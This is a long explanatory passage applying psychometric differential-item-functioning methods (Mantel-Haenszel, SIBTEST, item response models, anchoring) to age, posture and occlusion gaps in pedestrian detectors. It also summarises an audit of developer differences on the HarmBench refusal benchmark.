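The pictures come from EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, a collection of street scenes from 31 European cities. It records which way each pedestrian faces and the position and visibility of 17 points on the body, from the ankles to the nose. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used the 194,909 pedestrians whose bounding boxes were more than 60 pixels high, and wrote rules that turn the points into labels.

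A pedestrian's legs count as apart if either knee bends by more than 12 degrees, or if the lines from hip to ankle spread by more than 10 degrees and meet above the ankles. Otherwise the legs count as together (39% of pedestrians), which usually means the person is standing still. Elbows count as bent if at least one bends by 90 degrees or more, as when someone holds a phone (25%). Body direction is front, back or side. Because the rules work on flat images, they can miss a knee or elbow that bends towards the camera, so some people walking straight at the car are grouped with those standing still.

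Five of the detectors specialise in pedestrians: ALFNet, CSP, MGAN, F2DNet and a version of Cascade R-CNN. The other three are versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025. The small YOLOv12-S and the larger YOLOv12-X had no special training on pedestrians, and the third is a copy of YOLOv12-S trained further on CityPersons.

### Which gaps persist among large figures

All eight detectors missed people with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart, and people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones. Most also did worst on people seen from the side, who are often the ones crossing the road. To check whether size could explain this, Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on figures more than 110 pixels high, about half of the total. These are the average gaps in miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.25, in percentage points:

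| Missed more often / less often | All figures | Figures above 110 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together / apart | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Elbows straight / bent | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Side view / front view | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Side view / back view | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Front view / back view | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The paper reports only how much each average changed, so the last column is a calculation. The changes for body direction are consistent with each other only if they refer to the absolute size of the gap, which means four of the five gaps are larger among large figures. No gap changed sign, and the paper reports the same for hidden joints.

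Small figures are therefore not the source of these gaps. Large figures are presumably easier to detect, so a gap that stays the same in percentage points would be wider in odds. However, setting a minimum height doesn't match people on height, and those standing still could be farther from the car on average than those walking.

Hidden joints affected detection more than posture did. Averaged over the detectors, hiding a joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points for the lower body, 12.2 for the arms and shoulders, and 4.7 for the head. These effects overlap and can't be added up, because a parked car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well.

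### How the confidence threshold changes the gap

For YOLOv12-S without the extra training, the gap between people with a hidden left ankle and people with a visible one depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Overall miss rate | Missed, ankle visible / hidden | Gap in points | Odds ratio for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1% / 14% | 13.2 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 8% / 41% | 32.7 | 7.9 |
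| 0.50 | 31.3% | 17% / 56% | 39.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.75 | 62.0% | 51% / 84% | 33.1 | 5.0 |

Khoshkdahan and colleagues publish the overall rates, the gaps and an effect size called Cohen's h. The two groups' miss rates and the odds ratios are approximate values calculated from these figures.

At a threshold of 0, the detector finds nearly everybody, so the miss rates for people with hidden and visible ankles can differ only slightly (a floor effect). At 0.75, it already misses most people with hidden ankles, so their miss rate has little room to rise while the rate for the others keeps rising (a ceiling effect). If hiding the ankle always multiplied the odds of a miss by six, the gap would be 5 percentage points when the detector missed 1% of people with visible ankles, 42 points when it missed 29%, and 8 points when it missed 90%. Changing the threshold could likewise widen or narrow an age gap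 in percentage points, even if children's relative disadvantage stayed the same.

The odds ratio avoids this problem, but here it also falls, from about 14 to 5. In the factor model described earlier, with logistic error, raising the threshold lowers every pedestrian's log-odds of detection by the same amount, so the odds ratio doesn't change. YOLOv12-S evidently doesn't follow that model. For a DIF analysis, the same detector at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 is therefore two different items. A developer should test the threshold the car will use and a few on either side of it.

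Measuring gaps in odds rather than percentage points can also change which detector looks less biased. Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that Cascade R-CNN has the smallest bias. For a hidden left ankle at a threshold of 0.25, its gap is 6.4 points, against 16.8 for CSP. But Cascade R-CNN misses only 5.6% of people at that threshold, while CSP misses 25.1%. In odds, CSP has the smaller gap, with a ratio of about 2.4 compared with 3.1 for Cascade R-CNN.

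The thresholds are not equivalent either, because each detector has its own confidence scale. We can instead compare the detectors at thresholds where they miss similar shares of people. Cascade R-CNN at 0.75 misses 10.8% and has a gap of 11.9 points, F2DNet at 0.25 misses 11.4% and has a gap of 11.7 points, and CSP at 0 misses 12.6% and has a gap of 7.9 points. The comparison is still incomplete because CSP may produce many more false positives when it keeps every prediction, and the paper does not report false positives.

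### DIF as the effect of a second trait

Psychometricians have a general explanation for how a difference in something like posture turns into DIF. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, distinguish the target ability θ, which a test is meant to measure, from a nuisance trait η, which it is not meant to measure but which also affects the answers. In the wordy division problem, η would be skill in reading. If P(θ, η) is the chance of success, the curve that an analyst sees for group g is

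T(θ, g) = average of P(θ, η) over the members of group g at level θ

Two people with the same θ and η have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to. The curves T can still differ, because the groups may differ in η at the same θ.

For this to happen, the item must depend on η and the groups must differ in η after matching on θ. *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024) calls this combination a "perfect storm" and illustrates it with a simulated test of 30 questions that range from pure θ to pure η. One group was stronger in θ and the other in η. Matching on θ alone flagged questions 9 to 30 every time. Matching on the total score flagged the first 9 and the last 9, which mainly measure one trait or the other. Matching on both traits at once flagged none.

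Posture, occlusion and clothing can each be η in a detector test that matches people on box height. For example, darker clothes might explain the night-time gender gap.

We can use the miss rates of YOLOv12-S to see how much difference a second trait makes. At a threshold of 0.25, it finds about 92% of people whose left ankle is visible and 59% of people whose left ankle is hidden. Suppose that these rates apply to everyone at a certain box height, whatever their age, and that 36% of adults at that height have a hidden ankle. The shares for children are invented:

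| Children with a hidden ankle | Adults found | Children found | MH D-DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 76% | −0.6 |
| 70% | 80% | 69% | −1.4 |

Even when twice as many children as adults have hidden ankles, the result stays just below class C. Occlusion could easily produce a small age gap after matching on height, but it would have to differ greatly between the groups to produce a large one.

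A second trait can also produce the pattern expected under the third account of the age gap, a flatter response to children. Suppose most children with small boxes are in the open, like the adults, while many with large boxes are partly hidden as they step out from between parked cars. The gap would then grow with box height, and logistic regression would show a negative interaction, even though the detector extracts as much information from a child's image as from an equally visible adult's.

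Ackerman and Ma also show that DIF can arise between groups with identical distributions of both traits if the groups solve a question in different ways. In their simulation, members of the reference group could make up for weakness in one skill with strength in the other, but members of the focal group could not do this on some questions. A detector could behave similarly if it recognised an adult from the head and shoulders alone but also needed to see the legs to recognise a child.

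### How much of an age gap could posture explain?

Brandão suggested that children are harder to detect partly because they run, play and bend down. The results on posture partly contradict this. A running child has bent knees or legs apart, and detectors found such people more easily than those who stood still. Crouching may still be a problem, but the posture rules put a crouching child in the same group as a striding adult, so the study can't show whether it is.

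Posture could contribute to the age gap in the other direction if children stand still more than adults do. If stance has the same effect at every age, its contribution is

difference in the share with legs together × 6.8 points

If 60% of children and 40% of adults had their legs together, stance would explain 1.4 points of the 20-point gap that Li and colleagues found between the two groups. Even in the impossible case where all the children and none of the adults did, it would explain only 6.8 points. A hidden left ankle has an average effect of 22.7 points, so explaining the whole gap would take a difference of 88 percentage points between children and adults in how often that ankle is hidden. Li and colleagues had also left out heavily occluded people. I therefore doubt that posture and occlusion account for most of the gap, unless they affect the detection of children more than that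 of adults.

A researcher needs labels for both age and pose to replace the made-up shares with real ones. Two of the four datasets that Li and colleagues labelled by age come from EuroCity Persons, as do these pose labels, so a sensible first step would be to look for pedestrians who have both labels.

### Adding posture to the regression

If posture labels are available, the analyst can add them to the logistic regression alongside box height and see whether the age coefficient shrinks. Exam researchers have begun to do something similar with records of how people use a computer during a test. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that adds one feature of this behaviour at a time until the remaining difference between the groups is no longer significant.

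Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, combine many such features into a single substitute for the nuisance trait. They choose the weights so that knowing a person's group improves the prediction of their answer as little as possible. They applied this to 13 problem-solving tasks and 8,398 adults. In one task, sorting emails into folders, the substitute reflected how much people dragged and dropped the emails with the mouse. Older people may have been less used to dragging and dropping, a skill that has little to do with solving problems.

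The method can remove too much DIF. Chen and colleagues point out that including every available feature would in theory eliminate DIF but leave a model that reveals little about the target trait. Features that predict group membership almost perfectly can also make the group difference disappear. They consider this unlikely with records of computer use, but it is a serious risk with pedestrians. The 17 body points include the ears, shoulders, hips and ankles, so they show the size of the head relative to the body, which largely reveals whether someone is a child. An analyst who added this ratio to the regression might see the age coefficient vanish even if the detector had learned only what adults look like. It would be better to choose a few features in advance, such as stance, body direction and the share of the body in view, and leave out body proportions.

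Training can also change which features matter. After the extra training on CityPersons, the effect of a hidden left ankle on YOLOv12-S fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points at a threshold of 0.25, although the overall miss rate rose slightly. The gap between side and front views grew from 0.3 to 4.0 points. An analyst would therefore have to repeat the regression after each round of training.

### Bands that are too wide

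Even if posture, occlusion and clothing are the same for both age groups, matching on box height can produce false DIF if the bands are wide, because the children within each band will tend to be smaller than the adults.

The made-up detector described earlier has no penalty for children, and its log-odds of detection are 4 ln(h/50) for a box h pixels high. Suppose an analyst puts everyone from 60 to 110 pixels in one band, where the average adult is 90 pixels high and the average child 75. At those heights, the detector finds 91% of adults and 84% of children. The odds ratio is 2.07 and the MH D-DIF is −1.7, which puts the detector in class C even though it has no DIF.

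The false gap in log-odds is about 4 ln(90/75), or 0.73, so it depends on the ratio between the average heights. If the top of each band is 10% higher than the bottom, as in a band from 80 to 88 pixels, the false gap can't exceed 0.38 in log-odds, or 0.9 on the ETS scale, which keeps it within class A for this detector. A detector more sensitive to size would need narrower bands.

About 20 such bands would cover box heights from 60 to 400 pixels. Exam makers can't always match so finely. *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF* (Allen and Donoghue, 1992) found that giving each total score its own band worked very badly on tests of 5 or 10 questions, and that wider bands did better. The abstract of *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure* (2015) calls the evidence on band width inconclusive.

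For pedestrians, narrow bands seem better. Box height is a much finer measure than a score out of 5, and with 33 adults for every child, a band that contains children will rarely lack adults. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure works with many small tables. A band adds nothing to the odds ratio if it lacks one of the groups or if the detector found everyone in it.

### Errors in the matching variable

Even very narrow bands don't help if the matching variable is inaccurate. DeMars (2010), in *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact*, warns that groups with the same observed score may differ in true proficiency, which can lead to false findings of DIF. This happens because of regression towards the mean. Among pupils with the same mediocre score, those from a strong group have probably had worse luck than those from a weak group.

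The standard estimate of a person's true value is

group average + reliability × (observed value − group average)

where reliability is the share of the variation in observed values that is real. Suppose that we had a measure of visibility, expressed as the box height at which a person in plain view would be equally easy to see. Adults average 120 pixels on it and children 80, and its reliability is 0.6 in both groups. Among people who measure exactly 100, the estimate is 108 for adults and 92 for children. The made-up detector would find 95.6% of these adults and 92.0% of these children, which again looks like class C DIF (−1.5).

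Logistic regression doesn't solve this problem because regression methods treat the matching variable as if it were precisely measured, as Martinková, Netík and Hladká (2024) note in *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules*.

In exams, the error is sometimes harmless. Guo and Dorans (2019), in *Observed Scores as Matching Variables in Differential Item Functioning*, show that when all questions discriminate equally well, matching on the total score gives almost the same DIF values as matching on the true score. When discrimination varies, matching on the total can make a question without DIF appear to have it, but weighting each question by its discrimination largely fixes this. These results depend on the matching variable being a sum of answers, so they don't necessarily apply to box height.

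### SIBTEST and its regression correction

Shealy and Stout designed their procedure, now known as SIBTEST, to deal with this kind of error. The analyst divides the test into a valid subtest, whose questions measure only the target ability, and a studied subtest, which contains one or more suspect questions. People with the same score k on the valid subtest form a band. In each band, the analyst calculates Y(g, k), the average score of each group g on the studied subtest.

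The regression correction then moves both averages to the same level of ability. Let V(g, k) be the estimated true score of people in group g who scored k, and V(k) the midpoint between the two groups' estimates. The corrected average is

Y*(g, k) = Y(g, k) + M(g, k) × [V(k) − V(g, k)]

Here M(g, k) is the local slope, meaning how much the studied score rises per unit of true score between the neighbouring bands k − 1 and k + 1. The overall measure of DIF is

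β = Σ p(k) × [Y*(reference, k) − Y*(focal, k)]

where p(k) is the share of all examinees in band k. To test whether β differs from zero, the analyst divides it by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

In the example with a reliability of 0.6, the midpoint is 100 pixels. The correction moves the adults down by 8 pixels, which lowers their detection rate from 95.6% to about 94.4%. It moves the children up by 8 pixels, which raises their rate from 92.0% to about 94.5%, so the false gap of 3.6 points almost disappears.

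For a single question, Shealy and Stout roughly classify a β of 0.05 to 0.1 as moderate and anything higher as large. The uncorrected gap of 0.036 would fall below moderate on this scale, although it is in class C on the ETS scale. The floor effect again explains the difference. β is measured in probability, and it stays small here because this detector misses few people of either age.

Shealy and Stout tried the procedure in 84 simulated settings. Both SIBTEST and the Mantel-Haenszel procedure kept the false alarm rate reasonably close to the intended 5%, even when the groups were a standard deviation apart in ability. They did not claim that either was better in this respect. An advantage of SIBTEST is that it can test several questions together and so detect small biases that add up.

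To use it on a pedestrian detector, a researcher would need a counterpart for each of its parts:

| Part of SIBTEST | In an exam | For a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Valid subtest | Questions that measure only the target ability | A measure of visual signal that works equally well for children and adults |
| Studied subtest | The suspect questions | Hit or miss at a fixed threshold |
| Reliability | How well the valid questions agree with each other | Repeated independent measurements, analysed separately for children and adults |
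| Local slope | Average scores in neighbouring bands | Enough children at neighbouring box heights |

Reliability is the hardest of these to supply. According to *SIBTEST*, a software description from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, the correction uses a reliability index based on the answers to the questions. Box height has no separate questions, but its reliability could be estimated by having two annotators draw the same boxes independently. If their errors had a standard deviation of 4 pixels and the true heights had a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the reliability would be 0.99, and the correction would hardly change anything.

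That figure describes only how well the annotators measured height, not how well height represents the visual signal, which also depends on occlusion and contrast. SIBTEST can't correct for this because hidden legs and dull clothing are lasting differences between pedestrians rather than random errors. A researcher has to measure them and match on them separately.

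## Item response models of AI systems: can a panel of detectors show a fault they all share?

Measuring occlusion, contrast and clothing separately for thousands of pedestrians would be slow. A faster way is to estimate how hard each pedestrian is to see from the results of other detectors. A pedestrian is probably easy to see if seven other detectors find them and hard to see if all seven miss them, whatever the reason. Exam makers do the same when they match candidates on their answers to the other questions. This method fails if every detector in the panel has the same fault, such as missing children more often than equally visible adults. Children would then seem harder to see than they are, and matching pedestrians on the panel's results would hide the fault.

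### The two-parameter model

The item model from the first section, log-odds of success = aθ + d, has an equivalent form that gives the probability directly:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the two-parameter item response model. The discrimination a is the same as before. The difficulty b is the trait level at which the chance of success is 50%, and it equals −d/a. If b is 1 and a is 2, examinees at trait levels 0, 1 and 2 succeed 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. If a is 1 instead, they succeed 27%, 50% and 73% of the time.

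The analyst starts with only a table that has a row for each examinee, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for success or failure. A program then searches for the traits (θ) and item parameters (a and b) that make this table most probable. Two variants of this model are the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, and the three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing.

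### Detectors as examinees, images as items

Researchers who apply these models to AI usually reverse the roles described in the first section and treat the AI systems as the examinees. *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested 91 image classifiers, with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, as the test items. The ten most discriminating photographs ranked the classifiers in nearly the same order as the whole collection did (a rank correlation of 0.85). The model assumes that one ability explains all the results, which the researchers call a weak assumption because different classifiers can be good at different things.

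In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the same with 14 programs that try to recognise machine-written text. The items were 32,000 texts, half written by people, and the model needed five abilities to describe the programs. Whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a property of the item here, and it was more strongly related to the item parameters than length or subject area was.

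If we treated pedestrian detectors this way, "child" or "adult" would likewise describe the item. Images of children would get a higher difficulty b because detectors miss them more often, but this only restates the raw gap in miss rates. The model would give the same b to a child who is hard to see and to a child whom the detectors never learned to recognise.

DIF also has a different meaning here because it compares groups of detectors. For example, it can test whether general-purpose and specialised detectors of equal overall ability differ in how often they find the child in a particular image. That could help a developer choose between types of detector, but it doesn't compare children with adults.

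### A DIF audit of a safety benchmark

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit from October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied such an analysis to HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts that try to get a language model to do something harmful. They took the results of 81 models from a public leaderboard. Two other language models had judged every answer, and they counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. They dropped two prompts, which left 398 items.

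They first checked whether a single trait, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain the results, by fitting various models to 80% of the answers and predicting the rest. The best single-trait model had a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.322. A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reduced this to 0.258, so a single score mixes several behaviours.

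For the DIF analysis, they compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to each prompt. With 398 prompts, an ordinary test at the 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. To avoid this, they simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer made no difference, and set the cut-off so that the largest test statistic exceeded it in only 5% of the tables. If no prompt has DIF, this leaves a 5% chance of flagging any. They repeated the analysis with a form of logistic regression that uses the ability estimates instead of bands.

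| Models matched on | Prompts flagged, OpenAI against Anthropic: Mantel-Haenszel / logistic |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 / 17 |
| Score on the same type of request (3 types) | 1 / 2 |
| Score on the same topic (7 topics) | 2 / 5 |

They also compared closed models with models whose weights anyone can download. The closed models passed far more often (average score 0.776 versus 0.507), but no prompt showed DIF under any kind of matching.

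The fall from 13 flags to 1 fits Ackerman and Ma's general explanation for DIF, which here would mean that the overall score matched the models on the wrong mixture of traits. But Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the fall could have another cause. If one developer's models did worse on every copyright prompt than their overall ability would suggest, their copyright scores would be lower too, so matching on those scores would make the difference disappear.

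The study had only eleven Anthropic models across three bands, fewer than four per band on average, so an analysis with such a strict cut-off could easily miss moderate DIF. Models from one developer also share training methods, and Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the number of flags under the overall score. One of the two judges was an OpenAI model, and if it scored other OpenAI models more leniently on certain prompts, the result would look like DIF between developers.

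### Fair-IRT: splitting unfairness between people and models

In *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory*, Xu, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two sources of unfairness that the reversed mapping leaves mixed. In their method, Fair-IRT, the examinees are prediction models, the items are people, and the response is a fairness score S. For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they change only the person's recorded sex and measure how much the predicted probability changes. S is 1 minus the size of this change, and they call a prediction unfair if S is below 0.5.

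In the simplest version of their model,

log((1 − S)/S) = person's share + model's share

and a positive total means unfair treatment. They tried the method on 24 models of income and 15 models of law students' grades, with 1,000 people in each test. For one person in the income data, number 343, the person's share was 1.24. A simple linear model had a share of −0.05, which gives a total of 1.19 and a fairness score of about 0.23. The fairest model had a share of −2.92, for a total of −1.69 and a score of about 0.84. Altogether, 9 of the 24 models treated this person unfairly.

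Xu and colleagues' numbers don't justify their conclusion that the linear model's unfairness to person 343 comes mainly from the person. The model's average score over all 1,000 people was only about 0.42, so it was unfair on average, yet its share of the unfairness is almost zero. Only one of the 24 models has a positive share.

The expected fairness scores don't determine where the scale has its zero. If we add 1 to every model's share and subtract 1 from every person's, all the totals stay the same, and so do the expected scores. The zero depends instead on an assumption about how widely scores scatter around their expected values, which has nothing to do with who or what causes the unfairness. If all 24 models had learned the same bias from the same data, the method would record it as a property of the people it harms.

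Fair-IRT can still rank models by fairness and identify people whom most models treat badly. It also finds people whom the fairer models treat worse than the less fair ones do, which could reveal an unusual problem. It handles only one sensitive attribute and one fairness measure at a time, and it works only if the models differ in fairness.

### FairTree: searching for groups with high error

Both methods described so far need many AI systems. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a technique called the Rasch tree to examine a single system. A Rasch tree starts with all test takers in one group and checks whether the difficulty of the questions changes with a recorded characteristic, such as age. It splits the group where the change is greatest and repeats the search in each part. FairTree does this with prediction errors instead of question difficulties.

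To test for a change with age, the program lines people up from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of their errors:

W(k) = (sum of the first k errors − k × average error) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of the errors. If age makes no difference, W stays close to zero. If W moves further than 1.358 from zero, the change is significant at the 5% level. Suppose there are 400 people, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 at every age, and the model's predictions are 0.3 lower for the youngest 100 than for the others. W would reach about −2.2 at the hundredth person, and the program would split the group there. A second running total, of squared errors, shows whether predictions are more erratic for some people even if they are right on average.

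Debelak's simulations had false alarm rates of 2% to 5%. With 500 people in two equal groups whose average errors differed by 0.2, the running total found the difference 94% of the time, compared with 9% for a test that shuffles people between groups. When the difference was 0.25, the running total found it 91% of the time if the affected group made up 100 of the 500 people, but 32% of the time if the group had 50 people.

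Debelak tested FairTree on census data with a model that predicts high incomes, adding a constant error for people under 25 and random noise for those who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree found both faults and did not flag a control variable made by shuffling people's ages. With ages grouped into decades, however, it put the boundary at 35 instead of 25.

In the simulation most relevant to pedestrians, boys and girls tended to write essays on different topics, and only the topic affected the errors. FairTree detected a problem in every data set but correctly singled out the topic in only 66% of them. Age and box height are also correlated, so a tree could split on age because children are small, or on box height because the detector does badly on children. Even a correct split on age would show only that errors differ, since FairTree doesn't first match people on visual signal.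 The second running total would add little if we recorded only hits and misses, because the miss rate alone determines how much such results vary.

### Matching pedestrians on the other detectors' results

To compare children with adults, we must return to the first mapping, in which the pedestrian is the examinee and each detector is an item. With eight detectors, the matching variable for any one of them is the number of the other seven that find the pedestrian. Psychometricians call this a rest score. It reflects everything that makes a person hard to detect, including things nobody has thought to measure.

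A rest score from 0 to 7 is coarse, and it may carry less information than it seems to. The item response model assumes that the detectors' results are independent of each other given the visual signal. Detectors of similar design probably violate this assumption, since they will tend to miss the same people for the same reasons. Wallin and Huang add that a total score captures all the information the answers contain about the trait only if all items discriminate equally well.

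These are problems of precision, and a larger and more varied panel would reduce them. It would not help with a shared fault.

### Why the panel cannot reveal a shared fault

Suppose that detector j has discrimination a_j and easiness d_j and treats both groups alike, but every child's signal is lower than we thought by the same amount c. A child whom we had placed at θ is really at θ − c, so the log-odds of detection are

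a_j(θ − c) + d_j = a_jθ + d_j − a_jc

We would get the same right-hand side if the signal were θ and the detector had a constant penalty of a_jc against children. For each child and detector, the two explanations give the same chance of detection.

Under the independence assumption, the probability of a child's row of hits and misses is the product of the probabilities for the single detectors, so it is the same under both explanations. The probability of the whole table is the product of the row probabilities over all pedestrians, so it is the same too. No calculation on the table can therefore favour one explanation over the other, even with more children or more detectors.

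For example, suppose one detector has a = 1 and d = 0, another has a = 2 and d = 1, and we place a child at θ = 1. The log-odds of detection are 0.5 and 2 if the child's signal is actually 0.5, and they are the same if the signal is 1 but the detectors have penalties of 0.5 and 1. In both cases, the detectors find such a child 62% and 88% of the time.

The same argument applies to the third explanation of the age gap, a flatter response to children. If every detector uses only a fraction k of a child's signal θ, the log-odds are a_j(kθ) + d_j. Faultless detectors would give the same log-odds if children's signals were k times what we thought, so a panel can't reveal this fault either if all its detectors share it.

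According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, the constant c is the only thing left undetermined if there are at least three items, both groups are very large, and each item's discrimination is the same in both groups. Under those conditions, we can use the panel to find how the detectors' penalties differ from each other, but not how large each penalty is.

### The eight detectors compared

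The raw miss rates that Li and colleagues published for eight detectors show how much the estimated penalties depend on which detectors are assumed to be fair. In the table below, each detector's gap is the log-odds of a miss for children minus the log-odds for adults. The last three columns show the penalty against children that each detector would have under three different assumptions about which detectors are fair, if all eight had the same discrimination parameter. A negative penalty means the detector favours children.

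| Detector | Child-adult gap | Penalty if the panel is fair on average | Penalty if CSP is fair | Penalty if Cascade R-CNN is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 1.63 | 0.46 | 1.11 | −0.27 |
| RetinaNet | 1.56 | 0.39 | 1.04 | −0.34 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.85 | 0.68 | 1.33 | −0.05 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.90 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 0 |
| ALFNet | 0.69 | −0.48 | 0.17 | −1.21 |
| CSP | 0.52 | −0.65 | 0 | −1.38 |
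| MGAN | 0.54 | −0.63 | 0.02 | −1.36 |
| PRNet | 0.67 | −0.50 | 0.15 | −1.23 |

The average gap is 1.17, which means the odds of a miss are about 3.2 times as high for children. We can't tell how much of this gap comes from children's weaker signal and how much from a fault that all eight detectors share, and either could account for all of it.

The differences between detectors are more informative. The gap averages 1.74 for the four general-purpose detectors and 0.60 for the four that specialise in pedestrians. With 591 children, the standard error of each gap is about 0.1, so chance can't explain the difference. The difference suggests relative DIF, meaning that the general-purpose detectors do worse on children, compared with adults, than the specialised ones do.

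Differing slopes could also produce this pattern. If no detector had a penalty, the gap would be roughly a_jc, so the general detectors would only need to be almost three times as sensitive to the visual signal as the specialised ones. The night-time results test this explanation, because darkness also weakens the signal. From day to night, the log-odds of missing an adult rose by an average of 0.50 for the general detectors and 1.41 for the specialised ones. If the general detectors were more sensitive to a single visual signal, their increase should have been the larger one, so a single trait with different slopes can't explain both results. The general detectors might still be more sensitive to size and less sensitive to light, which would require two traits but no DIF.

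Another explanation, which involves neither slopes nor age, is that the specialised detectors may miss many people of all ages for reasons unrelated to visibility. The two-parameter model doesn't allow for this. On average, the general detectors find 90.7% of adults and 65.1% of children. If we discard 32% of these detections at random, about 62% of adults and 44% of children remain, and the gap in log-odds shrinks to about 0.7, close to the specialised detectors' average.

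### Choosing an anchor from inside the panel

Exam makers usually set the zero point with one or more anchor questions. Wallin and Huang illustrate a bad choice of anchor with five questions, three with no DIF and two with DIF of 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst anchors on the last question, whose DIF is 0.8, it appears to have none, and the three sound questions appear to have DIF of −0.8. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes a real 13-question exam in which anchoring on the first question made nearly all the others appear to work differently for two groups of students. A rule that chose the anchor from the data picked the twelfth question.

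Another way to choose anchors from the data is purification, which means removing flagged items and matching people again. A simple version for the eight gaps is to remove the detector furthest from the average and recalculate until the rest agree. This removes Cascade R-CNN first, then Faster R-CNN, YOLOX and RetinaNet. The four specialised detectors remain, all within 0.1 of their average, and become the anchors. We would then conclude that the general detectors are biased against children.

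But the first step depended on a small difference, since Cascade R-CNN is 0.73 from the average and CSP is 0.65. If CSP had found about 17 more of the 591 children, which could easily happen by chance, it would have been removed first. MGAN, PRNet and ALFNet would have followed, leaving the four general detectors as the anchors, and the specialised detectors would have appeared biased in favour of children. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that when several items have DIF, purification can suffer from masking, in which faulty items hide each other, and from swamping, in which they make sound items look faulty.

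That paper instead proposes putting the zero where the sum of the absolute DIF values is smallest. For items with equal discrimination, this is the median. The rule gives the right answer if more than half of such items have no DIF. With our eight gaps it gives no single answer, because every point between 0.69 and 1.56 produces the same minimum sum.

Adding a ninth detector would make the median unambiguous, but it would not show whether the detectors share a fault. Exam makers have some reason to expect that most of their questions are sound, since they write and review them one at a time. Pedestrian detectors, however, learn from similar collections of photographs in which children are rare. If that shortage causes a fault, most or all of the detectors probably have it, including the median one.

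### Anchors from outside the panel

A measure that doesn't come from the detectors could set the zero point. It would have to reflect how visible a person is to the camera equally well for children and adults.

Lidar is one candidate because it measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives information about a pedestrian that doesn't depend on the camera. However, a program that finds people in lidar data is also a trained detector, and its training data may also have included too few children. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, compared three such programs with three camera-based detectors on the nuScenes driving data. Distance affected the lidar programs less than the camera-based ones, but posture and speed affected them more. The lidar programs were more likely to miss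 people who were standing, sitting or lying down than people who were moving. Occlusion affected both kinds of detector.

The raw number of laser pulses that return from a person's body would be a better anchor, because counting them doesn't require a trained program to recognise anyone. The number falls with distance and occlusion, much as the visible area in the image does. At the same distance, a 1.2-metre child with an adult's proportions would return about half as many pulses as a 1.7-metre adult. But the count is a poor measure of contrast in the camera image. Lidar supplies its own light, so someone in a dark coat at night may return plenty of pulses while hardly showing up in the photograph. So the count would work best as an anchor by day. The nuScenes labels distinguish children from adults, so a researcher could try this on existing data.

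People could also serve as the anchor. A researcher could flash each image on a screen for a fraction of a second and record how many viewers notice the pedestrian. The time limit is necessary because an annotator has already seen every labelled pedestrian. This measure would reflect the combined effect of contrast, clothing and occlusion. Using it assumes that people notice a child as readily as an equally visible adult, which may be wrong if they pay more attention to children.

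Asking people to judge visibility, or to judge the detector, would be riskier than asking a simple question, such as whether the person was on the left or the right. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed volunteers images of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it supposedly detected. The visibility of the people it missed affected the ratings, but their closeness to the tracks affected them most, although the instructions had explained that the AI couldn't assess such risks. Viewers might similarly be harsher about a missed child because a child seems more vulnerable.

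A simulator gives the most control, since a researcher can match child and adult figures on distance, size and fog at once. But a detector may respond differently to computer-generated children than to real ones.

To test whether the simulator's results carry over to real streets, a researcher could measure all eight detectors' penalties in the simulator and compare the differences between detectors in the two settings. These differences don't depend on where the zero is. If the general detectors' penalties exceeded the specialised ones' by about the same amount in both settings, that would be some evidence that the results carry over. A detector with no penalty in the simulator could then serve as the anchor for the street photographs. If the differences didn't match, the simulator would be a poor source of anchors for this panel.

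## Where a detector differs from a fixed test item

Researchers developed DIF methods for exam questions, which are the same for every candidate. The methods also assume that candidates work separately, answer each question once and state their own age and sex. Pedestrian detection violates all of these conditions in some way. Most of the differences only weaken a DIF test or can be corrected, but pedestrians who are small or mostly hidden have no age labels, so the test cannot be run on them.

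### What each study held fixed

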